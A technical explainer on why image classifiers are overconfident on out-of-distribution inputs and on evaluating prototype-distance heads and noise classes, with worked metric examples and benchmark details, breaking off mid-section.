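# Training classifiers to reject unfamiliar inputs with class prototypes and noise classes

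## Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. A standard network assigns every picture to one of its K known classes and has no option for "none of these". A digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe therefore returns a digit. It often assigns that digit a high probability, so the user gets no sign that anything is wrong.

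An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the training data and belongs to a known class, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from another source or belongs to an unknown class. A classifier's *confidence* is the highest class probability it assigns to an input. No known class is right for an OOD input, so any confidence well above chance (1/K for K classes) is overconfidence. Two training methods try to prevent this. One classifies inputs by their distance to learned class centres, called prototypes, and the other adds an extra output, called a noise class, for images that belong to no known class.

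### From picture to probability

The bulk of the network turns a picture x into a list of D numbers, the *embedding*. A final output layer then turns the embedding into K numbers, one per class. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write that last step as

$$z(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

where φ(x) is the embedding, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b is a list of offsets. The K numbers in z are the *logits*: raw scores, positive or negative, with no fixed scale. In ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), the embedding has 768 numbers. Its output layer for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, produces 1,000 logits.

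The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns a classifier's logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. Only the gaps between logits affect the result, so logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of −10 and −12. A picture that scores very low for every class can therefore get the same probabilities as one that scores high for every class. Softmax discards any information in the logits about how well the picture fits the known classes overall.

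Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy* loss. For a training picture whose true class is y, the loss is −log p_y, which is about 0.13 if the network gives the true class 0.88 and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the whole training set through repeated small adjustments to the weights. The loss never quite reaches zero, so widening the gaps between logits can keep lowering it, even on pictures that the network already classifies correctly. Every training picture belongs to a known class, so the loss does not cover OOD inputs, and the network's behaviour on them is a by-product of fitting the training pictures.

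A classifier that picks the class with the highest probability assigns every possible image to one of its K classes. Its confidence drops near the boundaries between classes, where two or more logits nearly tie, and rises away from them. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 therefore appropriately gets low confidence. But the boundaries only separate known classes, and none marks where the training data end. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings going back to 2016, including a 2020 remark by van Amersfoort and colleagues that ambiguity in the data is the only uncertainty softmax reliably captures.

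### Far from the training data

A classifier that takes a single number x and gives its two classes the logits x and −x has a softmax confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−2|x|)). This is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.88 at x = 1, and 0.99995 at x = 5. If all the training examples lay between −1 and 1, the input 5 would resemble none of them, yet the classifier would be nearly certain of its class only because 5 is far from the decision boundary at x = 0.

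*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of real networks behaves the same way. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t) for input t, so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units and linear layers changes slope only where some unit switches on or off. Its input space therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

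The proof follows one picture x while a factor α multiplies all its pixel values. As α grows, the picture moves outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and later re-enter it. There are only finitely many, so beyond some α the ray stays in a single region for good. From there on, the leading class k pulls ahead of every other class l at a steady rate g_l > 0, and the confidence is

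$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha g_l + c_l}}$$

with c_l a constant. As α grows the sum vanishes and the confidence goes to 1. The theorem needs the linear parts of the classes to differ from one another within each region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It holds for almost every x, the exceptions being directions in which two leading classes tie exactly.

Dividing all the logits by a constant T, a common way to soften probabilities, does not solve this problem. In the toy example with T = 10, the input 50 gets the confidence that 5 had before. Rejecting low-confidence answers also fails, because these unfamiliar inputs get the highest confidence.

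Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and a real image cannot be scaled up forever. They still tested the idea by starting from uniform random noise and finding the smallest scaling factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). The scaled inputs were no longer valid images. But when the researchers forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence on every dataset. Training on worst-case noise, their proposed remedy, cut that share to between 0% and about 50%. Scaling can therefore produce valid images that fool the network,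 though they are unusual images of noise with many pixels at full brightness.

Not every classifier extrapolates like this. In a radial basis function (RBF) network each logit is a weighted sum of terms e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l, and each term shrinks with distance. Far from all the examples every logit approaches zero, and softmax returns roughly 1/K for each class. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. If r is the distance to the nearest training example, every probability lies within ε of 1/K once

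$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

where A measures the largest difference between two classes' weights. With K = 10, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.6 is enough. They described getting a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Noise, fooling images and look-alikes

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported this overconfidence before the theorem was proved. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, they fed Gaussian random noise to a small MNIST classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. Uniform noise got 83%. They attributed this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in probability. The theorem does not formally cover their network, which used GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU. A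 digit image still received higher confidence than a Gaussian noise image about 90% of the time, so confidence was useful for ranking inputs even though it was far too high on noise.

Fostiropoulos and Itti (2022) reported in *Supervised Contrastive Prototype Learning* that a pretrained ResNet, a standard convolutional network, assigned 99% of uniform noise images to a single class, number 104, with high probability. They also found that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 was more confident on random noise than on ImageNet, measured by how far the top score was above the average. Their explanation is that unfamiliar images fall into whichever class has the least distinctive features. A simpler explanation may be that noise images of one kind differ pixel by pixel but share the same overall statistics. A network could easily give them nearly the same embedding, and would then assign them all to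 one class, whatever that class was like.

How overconfident current models still are depends on the inputs. A 2015 attack by Nguyen and colleagues evolves unrecognisable images until a classifier becomes confident about them. *SPOOF* (2025) reran it against modern convolutional and transformer networks, and it still worked. ViT-B/16 was the most susceptible, reaching near-certain wrong answers in substantially fewer queries than the convolutional models. This shows that such images exist and are easy to find, but not how often one would turn up by accident.

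Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, address the second question more directly. For each model, they set the confidence threshold so that 95% of genuine ImageNet images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. They tested seven selected types of simple synthetic image, including plain black, white and grey ones. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection let through at most 0.5% of any type. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained without that extra data, let through 60.5% of one type and under 1% of the other six. So crude inputs no longer reliably get high confidence from a strong pretrained model.

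Unfamiliar images that resemble a known class often pass. With the same rule, every photograph of a Galápagos fur seal passed the transformer, and 98.9% passed a pretrained ConvNeXt. ImageNet has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals. Donuts, which the models tend to mistake for bagels, passed the transformer 81% of the time and the ConvNeXt 76%. An image can pass without near-certain confidence. In an illustration in the same paper, the threshold was 38%, which is still far above chance with 1,000 classes.

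The theorem cannot be the explanation here, because a fur seal is not far from the training data in any sense. The more likely cause is overlap, where the network gives the fur seal an embedding that also fits a sea lion, and no later step can distinguish the two. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) credits Pearce and colleagues (2021) with finding that such overlap in the final layer matters more than extrapolation by softmax.

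Even where the embeddings differ, the confidence may not reflect the difference. Shin and Kim point out that confidence is one number computed from the whole embedding, so for small changes only movement along a single direction affects it. In ViT-B/16, the other 767 of 768 directions have no first-order effect. If the input in the toy example gains a second coordinate to which the output layer gives no weight, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1000) both get a confidence of 0.88, although the second may be a thousand units from anything in the training set.

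### Mistakes on known classes are a separate problem

Classifiers are also overconfident about ordinary pictures of known classes, and the literature uses "overconfidence" for both problems. For known classes, the standard is *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. This standard doesn't apply to OOD inputs, because none of the known classes is a correct answer for them. The ordinary networks that Hein and colleagues trained show how separate the two problems can be.

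| Training data | Accuracy on its own test images | Mean confidence on them | Mean confidence on images from another dataset | Mean confidence on noise | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.1% | 82.1% (handwritten letters) | 46.3% | 10% |
| SVHN | 96.5% | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 94.9% | 80.0% (SVHN) | 82.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.0% | 75.1% | 57.0% (SVHN) | 61.4% | 1% |

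On CIFAR-100, the network's average confidence is about seven points higher than its accuracy. The MNIST network's average confidence does not exceed its accuracy on digits, but it is 82% confident about handwritten letters. Some of that confidence is reasonable, since an O looks like a zero. Resemblance doesn't explain its 46% confidence on noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured about twice that on MNIST with a different network and different noise, so a noise-confidence figure applies only to the model and noise it was measured with.

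Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured confidence on the test images that their classifiers got wrong. It averaged 86% for MNIST, 80% for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100. These figures show that a classifier can be confidently wrong about ordinary images, but they do not prove poor calibration. A classifier that gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is well calibrated on average, even though all its mistakes carry 95% confidence. Recent models give confidences so close to 100% that it is very hard to tell correct answers from mistakes by eye. The strong CIFAR-10 classifier in *ADS-C* (2026), for example, has a median top-class probability above 0.99999.

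A method that fixes one problem may not fix the other. Softening the logits can make confidence on known classes match accuracy, but by the theorem it does not fix the high confidence on far-away inputs. Conversely, Shin and Kim report that OOD detectors consistently do worse than plain softmax confidence at catching mistakes on known classes. Anyone assessing a classifier therefore has to test for the two problems separately.

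Prototypes and noise classes are both meant to reduce overconfidence on OOD inputs. A prototype is a vector that represents a class, or part of one, in the embedding space. A *prototype head*, which Fostiropoulos and Itti use, replaces Wφ(x) + b with the distance or similarity between the embedding and each prototype. The system can then reject a picture whose embedding lies far from every prototype, provided that the decision uses the distance itself and not just softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. It still can't reject a fur seal whose embedding falls among those of the sea lions. A noise class keeps the usual output layer and adds output K + 1, which is trained to respond to *outlier data*: noise, synthetic images or real pictures from elsewhere that stand for everything unknown. Softmax can then assign probability to this output instead of to a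 known class. However, an ordinary extra logit is also a linear function of the embedding, so far from the data a known class's logit will exceed it in some directions. Some designs therefore use an extra logit that grows faster than linearly. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes a related and widely used approach, which keeps the K outputs and trains the network to give low confidence on outlier data.

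## Deciding what to reject and how to measure it

A builder first has to decide which inputs the classifier should reject. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, dogs and trucks, might be given coloured static, a photograph of a house number, a fox or a blurred dog. The static and the house number are *far OOD* because they plainly do not resemble the training data. The fox is *near OOD*, an unknown class that looks like a known one. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first report on a widely used benchmark, defines near-OOD images as differing from the training images only in content, while far-OOD images also differ obviously in style.

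It is less clear whether a classifier should reject the blurred dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts it as in-distribution because the right answer is still "dog", so rejecting it is a mistake. A builder may still prefer rejection if the classifier is often wrong on blurred pictures. The builder has to choose before testing, because the choice determines whether a rejection counts as a success or an error. The same question arises for known-class pictures with adversarial noise, which an attacker can also design to change the reject decision.

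Success on one kind of input is weak evidence of success on others, because classifiers fail on them for different reasons. Logits that grow with distance cause errors far from the training data, and overlapping embeddings cause them nearby. The vision transformer that accepted almost none of Bitterwolf and colleagues' synthetic images accepted every fur seal. Far inputs aren't always easier to reject than near ones. Zhang and colleagues scored plain softmax confidence by AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing gets 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. Their ImageNet classifier got 76% on near OOD and 85% on far OOD, but their CIFAR-100 classifiers got 80% on near and 78% on far. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a group of "extreme" OOD images because inputs that people assume to be the easiest can still defeat some detectors. Each kind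 of input therefore needs its own test set and separately reported results.

### Counting what gets through

Every rejection method gives an input x a score s(x), higher for more familiar inputs. The score might be the softmax confidence, the negative distance to the nearest prototype, or one minus the probability of the noise class. The classifier accepts x if s(x) is at least a threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. Two acceptance rates describe the result:

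$$A_{\text{in}}(\tau) = \frac{\text{in-distribution inputs with } s(x) \ge \tau}{\text{all in-distribution inputs}}, \qquad A_{\text{out}}(\tau) = \frac{\text{OOD inputs with } s(x) \ge \tau}{\text{all OOD inputs}}$$

The rejection rates are one minus these. Papers usually call A_in the true positive rate and A_out the false positive rate.

Suppose five in-distribution images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four OOD images score 0.92, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. At a threshold of τ = 0.75, the classifier accepts four of the five in-distribution images (80%) and one of the four OOD images (25%). Lowering τ to 0.60 makes it accept the fifth in-distribution image, but also a second OOD image.

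*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds at once. The curve plots A_in against A_out as τ moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random in-distribution input outscores a random OOD input. For n in-distribution scores s_i and m OOD scores t_j,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right)$$

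where **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The example has 20 pairs. The good images beat 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 of the OOD images respectively, which makes 16 of 20, or 80%.

The *false positive rate at 95% acceptance* (FPR@95) is measured at a single threshold. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of OOD images that pass at the threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution data, or A_out(τ₉₅) where A_in(τ₉₅) = 95%. With only five good images, the threshold has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so τ₉₅ is 0.60. Two of the four OOD images pass at that threshold, so FPR@95 is 50%.

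Papers differ in which inputs they count as positives when they define FPR@95, so the definition is worth checking. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of good inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, that threshold is just above 0.92 and rejects three of the five good images, or 60%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

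A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR@95. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested them on SVHN house numbers. Softmax confidence reached an average AUROC of 86%, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it rejected only about a quarter of the house numbers.

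Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of accepted images that are OOD does. If a classifier accepts 95% of good inputs and 50% of OOD inputs, it accepts 905 images from a stream of 900 good and 100 OOD images, and 5.5% of those are OOD. If half the stream is OOD, that share rises to 34%.

### Measuring overconfidence

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all nine scores in the example leaves it at 80%. A classifier that gave every good image 99% confidence and every OOD image 98% would have a perfect AUROC, but a user who saw the 98% would be badly misled. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that the standard measures take too little account of the threshold, and propose one that penalises poor separation between the two groups of scores.

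The direct measure of overconfidence is the mean confidence on OOD inputs:

$$\bar{c}_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{k \le K} p_k(x_j)$$

The maximum covers only the K known classes, because a high probability on a noise class is a correct rejection, not overconfidence. If the scores in the example are confidences from a ten-class model, their mean is (0.92 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.30)/4, or about 61%, against a chance level of 10%. The same mean could come from moderate confidence on every image or near-certainty on half of them, so it helps to also report the share of OOD inputs above a high confidence threshold. In the example, one in four exceeds 90%.

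For known classes the usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the N test images into bins by confidence, compares mean confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of images n_b:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here is a case with 100 test images and three bins.

| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
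|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 20 | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 60% to 90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Above 90% | 50 | 98% | 90% | 8 points | 4 points |

The ECE is 8 points. With a single bin it would be only 6, the difference between the overall mean confidence of 83% and the overall accuracy of 77%, because the underconfidence in the lowest bin would partly cancel the overconfidence in the other two. The number of bins therefore affects the result, so ECE figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same bins. A low ECE also doesn't make a classifier useful. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that gives each class 10% for every picture is right 10% of the time and has an ECE of zero.

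### Setting the threshold from known-class data

Setting a threshold doesn't require OOD data. The builder holds out some in-distribution images from training and tuning, scores them and sorts the scores. To reject a share α of in-distribution inputs, the builder sets the threshold at the score ranked αn + 1 from the bottom, where n is the number of held-out images. This table shows the settings for 1,000 held-out images. The last column allows about two standard errors for sampling variation.

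| Good inputs to lose | Threshold (rank from lowest score) | Likely true loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11th | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| 5% | 51st | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| 10% | 101st | 8% to 12% |
| 20% | 201st | 17.5% to 22.5% |

A threshold set to reject 5% of 5,000 held-out images should reject 5% of similar new images, to within about 0.6 percentage points. Training images can't replace the held-out ones because the network has fitted them. They tend to score higher than new images, so a threshold based on them would reject more than the intended share in use. Blur or a new camera can also raise the share rejected. Retraining shifts the scores, so each new version of the network needs its own threshold.

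The 5% is an average over classes, so a builder would also want to know the loss in each class. In a ten-class problem, an average of 5% could mean a loss of 32% in one class and 2% in each of the others. The classifier would have mislabelled some of the lost images anyway, so losing those does not reduce the number of correct answers.

The held-out images used to set the threshold must all belong to the known classes. A relabelling project called ReImageNet assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that 655 of these, or 1.3% of the validation set, show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labelled "electric ray". A threshold meant to reject 1% of good inputs could therefore reject mostly these mislabelled images, which would make it more lenient than intended.

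This procedure fixes A_in and leaves A_out unknown. Only OOD test data can show what gets through.

### Errors that flatter a method

Tuning on the test outliers is the most direct way to inflate a score. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the effect by fitting detectors either on half of the OOD dataset used for testing, with the other half held out for scoring, or only on different OOD datasets. On CIFAR-100 embeddings, a linear detector reached an AUROC of 94.5% when fitted on the test dataset and 74.7% when fitted only on others. A score that used no OOD data got 80.8%, so fitting appeared to improve detection by nearly 14 points but made it worse on new sources. On ImageNet, the detector reached 98.9% when fitted on the test dataset and 91.7% when fitted only on others, against 89.1% with no fitting.

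Test outliers should come from datasets that were not used to fit the detector. The detector learns what its fitting datasets look like, so even new images from them can inflate its results. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did not inflate results in Lee and Kang's tests, but a noise class fits far more than one constant to its outlier data, so it should be tested on entirely different datasets.

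Overlap between training and test outliers has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that classes in the first version of their benchmark overlapped in this way, which turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification. They also dropped some popular test sets of resized images because resizing had left visible artefacts that made detection trivial.

Some contamination lowers scores instead. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that in some ImageNet OOD test sets more than half the images contained objects from known classes, which lowered a method's score when it accepted them. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 33% on scanned documents to a class labelled OOD that the model had been trained on. After he removed the class from training, the same detector scored 91%. An AUROC well below 50% is a reason to inspect the data before blaming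 the method.

Testing only on far OOD inputs is a common and milder way to overstate a detector's performance. Most OOD datasets in the literature are far OOD, according to Zhang and colleagues. Rozumnyi and colleagues made a test set from their 655 mislabelled images. These are about as near as OOD gets, because each had once passed a human check as a member of a known class. The researchers tested combinations of eight ImageNet classifiers and 21 detectors, and even the best accepted 64% of these images when set to accept 95% of known-class images.

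### Random seeds and wrong labels

A network's random seed sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples. Szyc and colleagues trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. Accuracy barely varied, averaging 92.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They then scored each image by the distance from its embedding to the nearest training embeddings, with SVHN as the OOD set. The AUROC averaged 77%, but the best and worst seeds were 50 points apart.

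Scores computed from the logits were steadier in that experiment. Softmax confidence varied by about 3 points across the ten seeds. It varied by 15 points when a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on SVHN, and by 36 across eight seeds of a text classifier with 97.5% accuracy. Changing the train/test split also changed the AUROC substantially, while changing the random subset of OOD images changed it by only about a point. Most of the instability therefore comes from training the network, not from sampling the test set.

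Szyc and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier needs only the boundaries between classes, which come out much the same each time, while distance scores depend on the whole shape of each class in the embedding space. In their setup, that shape had to be estimated in some 2,000 dimensions from about 5,000 examples per class. Prototype methods also rely on distances, so they could have the same problem, but their training helps control the shapes of the classes, unlike the training of the ordinary networks in this study.

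The 50-point spread also looks unusually large. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller ResNet and a fixed recipe, and report a standard deviation of 0.14 points over three runs for a similar nearest-neighbour score, averaged over four far-OOD datasets. Other methods they tested vary by several points, and one by more than 15. Retraining a given setup seems to be the only way to know how stable it is.

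Three runs may not be enough to tell the best methods apart. If the AUROC has a standard deviation of 6 points between seeds, the mean of three runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the mean of ten about 2. In eight standard comparisons listed by Szyc and colleagues, the gap between the best and second-best methods ranges from 0.1 to 2.5 points. They recommend several training runs and confidence intervals instead of single figures.

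Mislabelled training data also makes OOD detection worse. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on clean and mislabelled versions of four image datasets and applied 20 detectors to each. When human annotators had mislabelled 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%. The best AUROC for softmax confidence across networks and seeds fell from 91% with clean labels to 85% with 9% wrong and 82% with 40% wrong. Labels flipped uniformly at random usually did more harm than the same number of human mistakes. Stopping training early, at the best validation accuracy, helped almost every detector.

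The same study split known-class images into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong. Softmax confidence typically separated the misclassified images from OOD images with an AUROC of about 50%, which is no better than chance. This matters little if the aim is to reject everything the classifier would get wrong, since both groups should be rejected, but it matters a great deal if someone will search the rejected images for new classes.

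### The OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD fixes the datasets and the procedure so that results from different papers are comparable. Version 1.5, released in June 2023, is still the standard. *Don't Replace, Complement*, for example, used it in November 2026. OpenOOD 1.5 has four main settings.

| Known classes | Near OOD | Far OOD | Outliers for training | Outliers for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
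| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | as for CIFAR-10 | as for CIFAR-10 | as for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | the other 800 ImageNet classes | held-out part of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | as for ImageNet-200 | as for ImageNet-200 | none | as for ImageNet-200 |

Tiny ImageNet contains shrunken photographs in 200 classes, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories. NINCO is the hand-checked set of 5,879 images by Bitterwolf and colleagues. For the CIFAR settings, Zhang and colleagues divided datasets into near and far groups by content. That was too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so there they used the label "near" for the datasets on which the detectors available in 2023 performed worse.

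Each method trains on the known classes, plus the training outliers if it uses any. Its settings are tuned on held-out known-class images and the tuning outliers, and it is tested on the remaining images. The classes of the training, tuning and test outliers do not overlap. Results are AUROC averaged over the datasets in each group, from three training runs in every setting except ImageNet-1K. A second track, "full-spectrum" detection, adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes, which the classifier should accept.

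Training outliers can come from the same source as the test images even when their classes don't overlap. The 597 training classes and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, so a noise class trained on the 597 classes is tested on near-OOD photographs from the same collection. Given Lee and Kang's results, the near-OOD score may be too high, and the far-OOD sets are a useful check on it. ImageNet-1K has no training outliers because Zhang and colleagues could not easily find images that didn't overlap with the test sets.

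The standard settings also contain no random or adversarial noise, and the benchmark doesn't report mean confidence on OOD inputs or calibration error, so a builder who needs these must add them. Other benchmarks go beyond everyday photographs. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) applies the same near and far structure to medical images and counts pictures from a different scanner as in-distribution. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides 3.1 million images in 444 classes from an industrial sorting machine, with OOD sets that run from near to far.

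## Replacing the output layer with distances to class centres

In the simplest prototype head, each known class k has one prototype m_k in the embedding space. The classifier handles an image x in four steps:

1. Compute the embedding φ(x).
2. Compute its squared distance to every prototype, $d_k(x) = \lVert\phi(x) - m_k\rVert^2$.
3. Choose the class with the smallest distance.
4. Return that class if the distance is at most a threshold T, and otherwise reject the image.

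If a class has several prototypes, the distance is measured to the nearest one. The builder sets the threshold T from held-out images of known classes, as for any other score. A single T rejects more images from classes whose embeddings are widely spread. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) therefore mentions giving each class its own threshold, though one shared threshold worked well in its MNIST experiments. Separate thresholds need many held-out images per class, because with only 50, a threshold that rejects 5% depends on the two or three most distant images.

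Classifying inputs by their distance to prototypes is older than deep learning. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen developed in 1988. That method places labelled prototypes among the data points and gives each new input the label of the nearest prototype. Kohonen's rule for moving the prototypes was a heuristic, but later versions minimise a loss function that approximates the classifier's error rate. These methods could not learn their own image features, so they fell behind neural networks at classifying images.

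LeNet-5, a character recogniser from 1998, learned features and classified them by distance. Its embedding had 84 numbers, and the prototype for each character was a stylised 7-by-12 bitmap of that character, with pixels of +1 and −1. Training moved the embedding of a handwritten 3 towards a small drawing of a 3. Its designers also considered training the prototypes, but if the loss only pulls embeddings towards prototypes, the network can reach zero loss by making all the prototypes identical and giving every image that same embedding. Any loss that trains prototypes therefore also has to push classes apart. The ordinary softmax layer later replaced this design. Habib Zadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to LeNet-5's need for several training tricks that its designers had tuned for MNIST.

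### Convolutional prototype learning

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, train the network and its prototypes together by gradient descent. They turn the distances into probabilities with a softmax over negative distances:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-\gamma d_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-\gamma d_j(x)}}$$

The constant γ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to distance. The cross-entropy loss −log p_y is low when an embedding is much closer to its own prototype than to any other, so it pushes the classes apart but does not require embeddings to be close to their own prototypes. With γ = 1, an embedding at squared distance 50 from its own prototype and 60 from the only other one has a loss of about 0.00005, so training barely moves it.

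Yang and colleagues therefore add a *prototype loss*, which penalises the distance itself:

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \lVert \phi(x) - m_y \rVert^2$$

With λ = 0.01, the prototype loss adds 0.5 for the embedding in the example, and training pulls the embedding towards its prototype. The researchers trained MNIST networks with two-number embeddings so that they could plot the results. Without the prototype loss, straight lines could separate the classes, much as in an ordinary network, but the classes were not compact. With the prototype loss, the classes formed tight clusters, which became tighter as λ grew.

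The change did not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the full method beat ordinary softmax by 0.1 to 0.5 points in each of four networks, a difference about the size of the variation between random seeds. On a set of 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, the two were almost equal, at 97.58% and 97.55%.

For the rejection test, Yang and colleagues trained on MNIST and treated CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. They report that the network rejected over 99% of the photographs while accepting over 99% of the digits. They tried two scores, the highest probability and the distance to the nearest prototype, at a range of thresholds. These are some of the results:

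| Network and score | Digits accepted | Photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax confidence | 99.14% | 25.17% |
| Prototype network, highest probability | 99.21% | 96.31% |
| Prototype network, highest probability, stricter threshold | 98.73% | 99.46% |
| Prototype network, nearest distance | 99.20% | 99.99% |

Only the distance score accepted more than 99% of digits while rejecting more than 99% of photographs. The probability score came close, with 98.96% accepted and 98.69% rejected at its most balanced setting. It probably did this well because most photographs landed between the digit clusters, where the distances nearly tie and the probabilities are low. The test could not show what happens to images that land elsewhere. It also used only one pair of very different datasets, and the small two-number embedding may have hurt the ordinary network's performance.

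### The distance-softmax trap

Softmax over distances can be as overconfident as an ordinary output layer. Suppose the embedding is a single number and two classes have prototypes at 0 and 4. An input with embedding 100 has squared distances of 10,000 and 9,216 from the prototypes. With γ = 1, softmax depends on the difference of 784, so it gives the second class a probability of about 1 − 10⁻³⁴⁰, which a computer rounds to 1. But the input is 96 units from the nearest prototype, so any sensible distance threshold would reject it.

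Expanding the square explains the result, as *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) points out:

$$-\lVert\phi - m_k\rVert^2 = -\lVert\phi\rVert^2 + 2m_k\cdot\phi - \lVert m_k\rVert^2$$

The term −‖φ‖² measures how far out the embedding lies, but it is the same for every class and cancels in softmax. The remaining terms form an ordinary linear layer with weights 2m_k and offsets −‖m_k‖². So if the rest of the network uses ReLU units, the theorem of Hein and colleagues about high confidence far from the training data also applies to a prototype head with softmax.

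Thresholding such a probability does not help. *Open-Set RF Fingerprinting via Improved Prototype Learning* (2023), which identifies radio transmitters from their signals, rewrites the rule as a threshold on the gap between the two smallest squared distances. An input passes if its nearest prototype is much closer than the second nearest, even if both are far away. The example's gap of 784 would pass any threshold that typical inputs pass, since an embedding exactly on a prototype has a gap of only 16.

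Using the plain distance instead of its square caps the probability at 98.2%, because the difference between an embedding's distances to two prototypes can never exceed the distance between those prototypes, which is 4 here. However, an embedding on the prototype at 4 also gets 98.2%, so the score still cannot separate the typical input from the one at 100. *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) nonetheless uses the plain distance, because it trained more stably and detected OOD inputs better in the paper's experiments.

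A more complete repair is to add a constant to the denominator:

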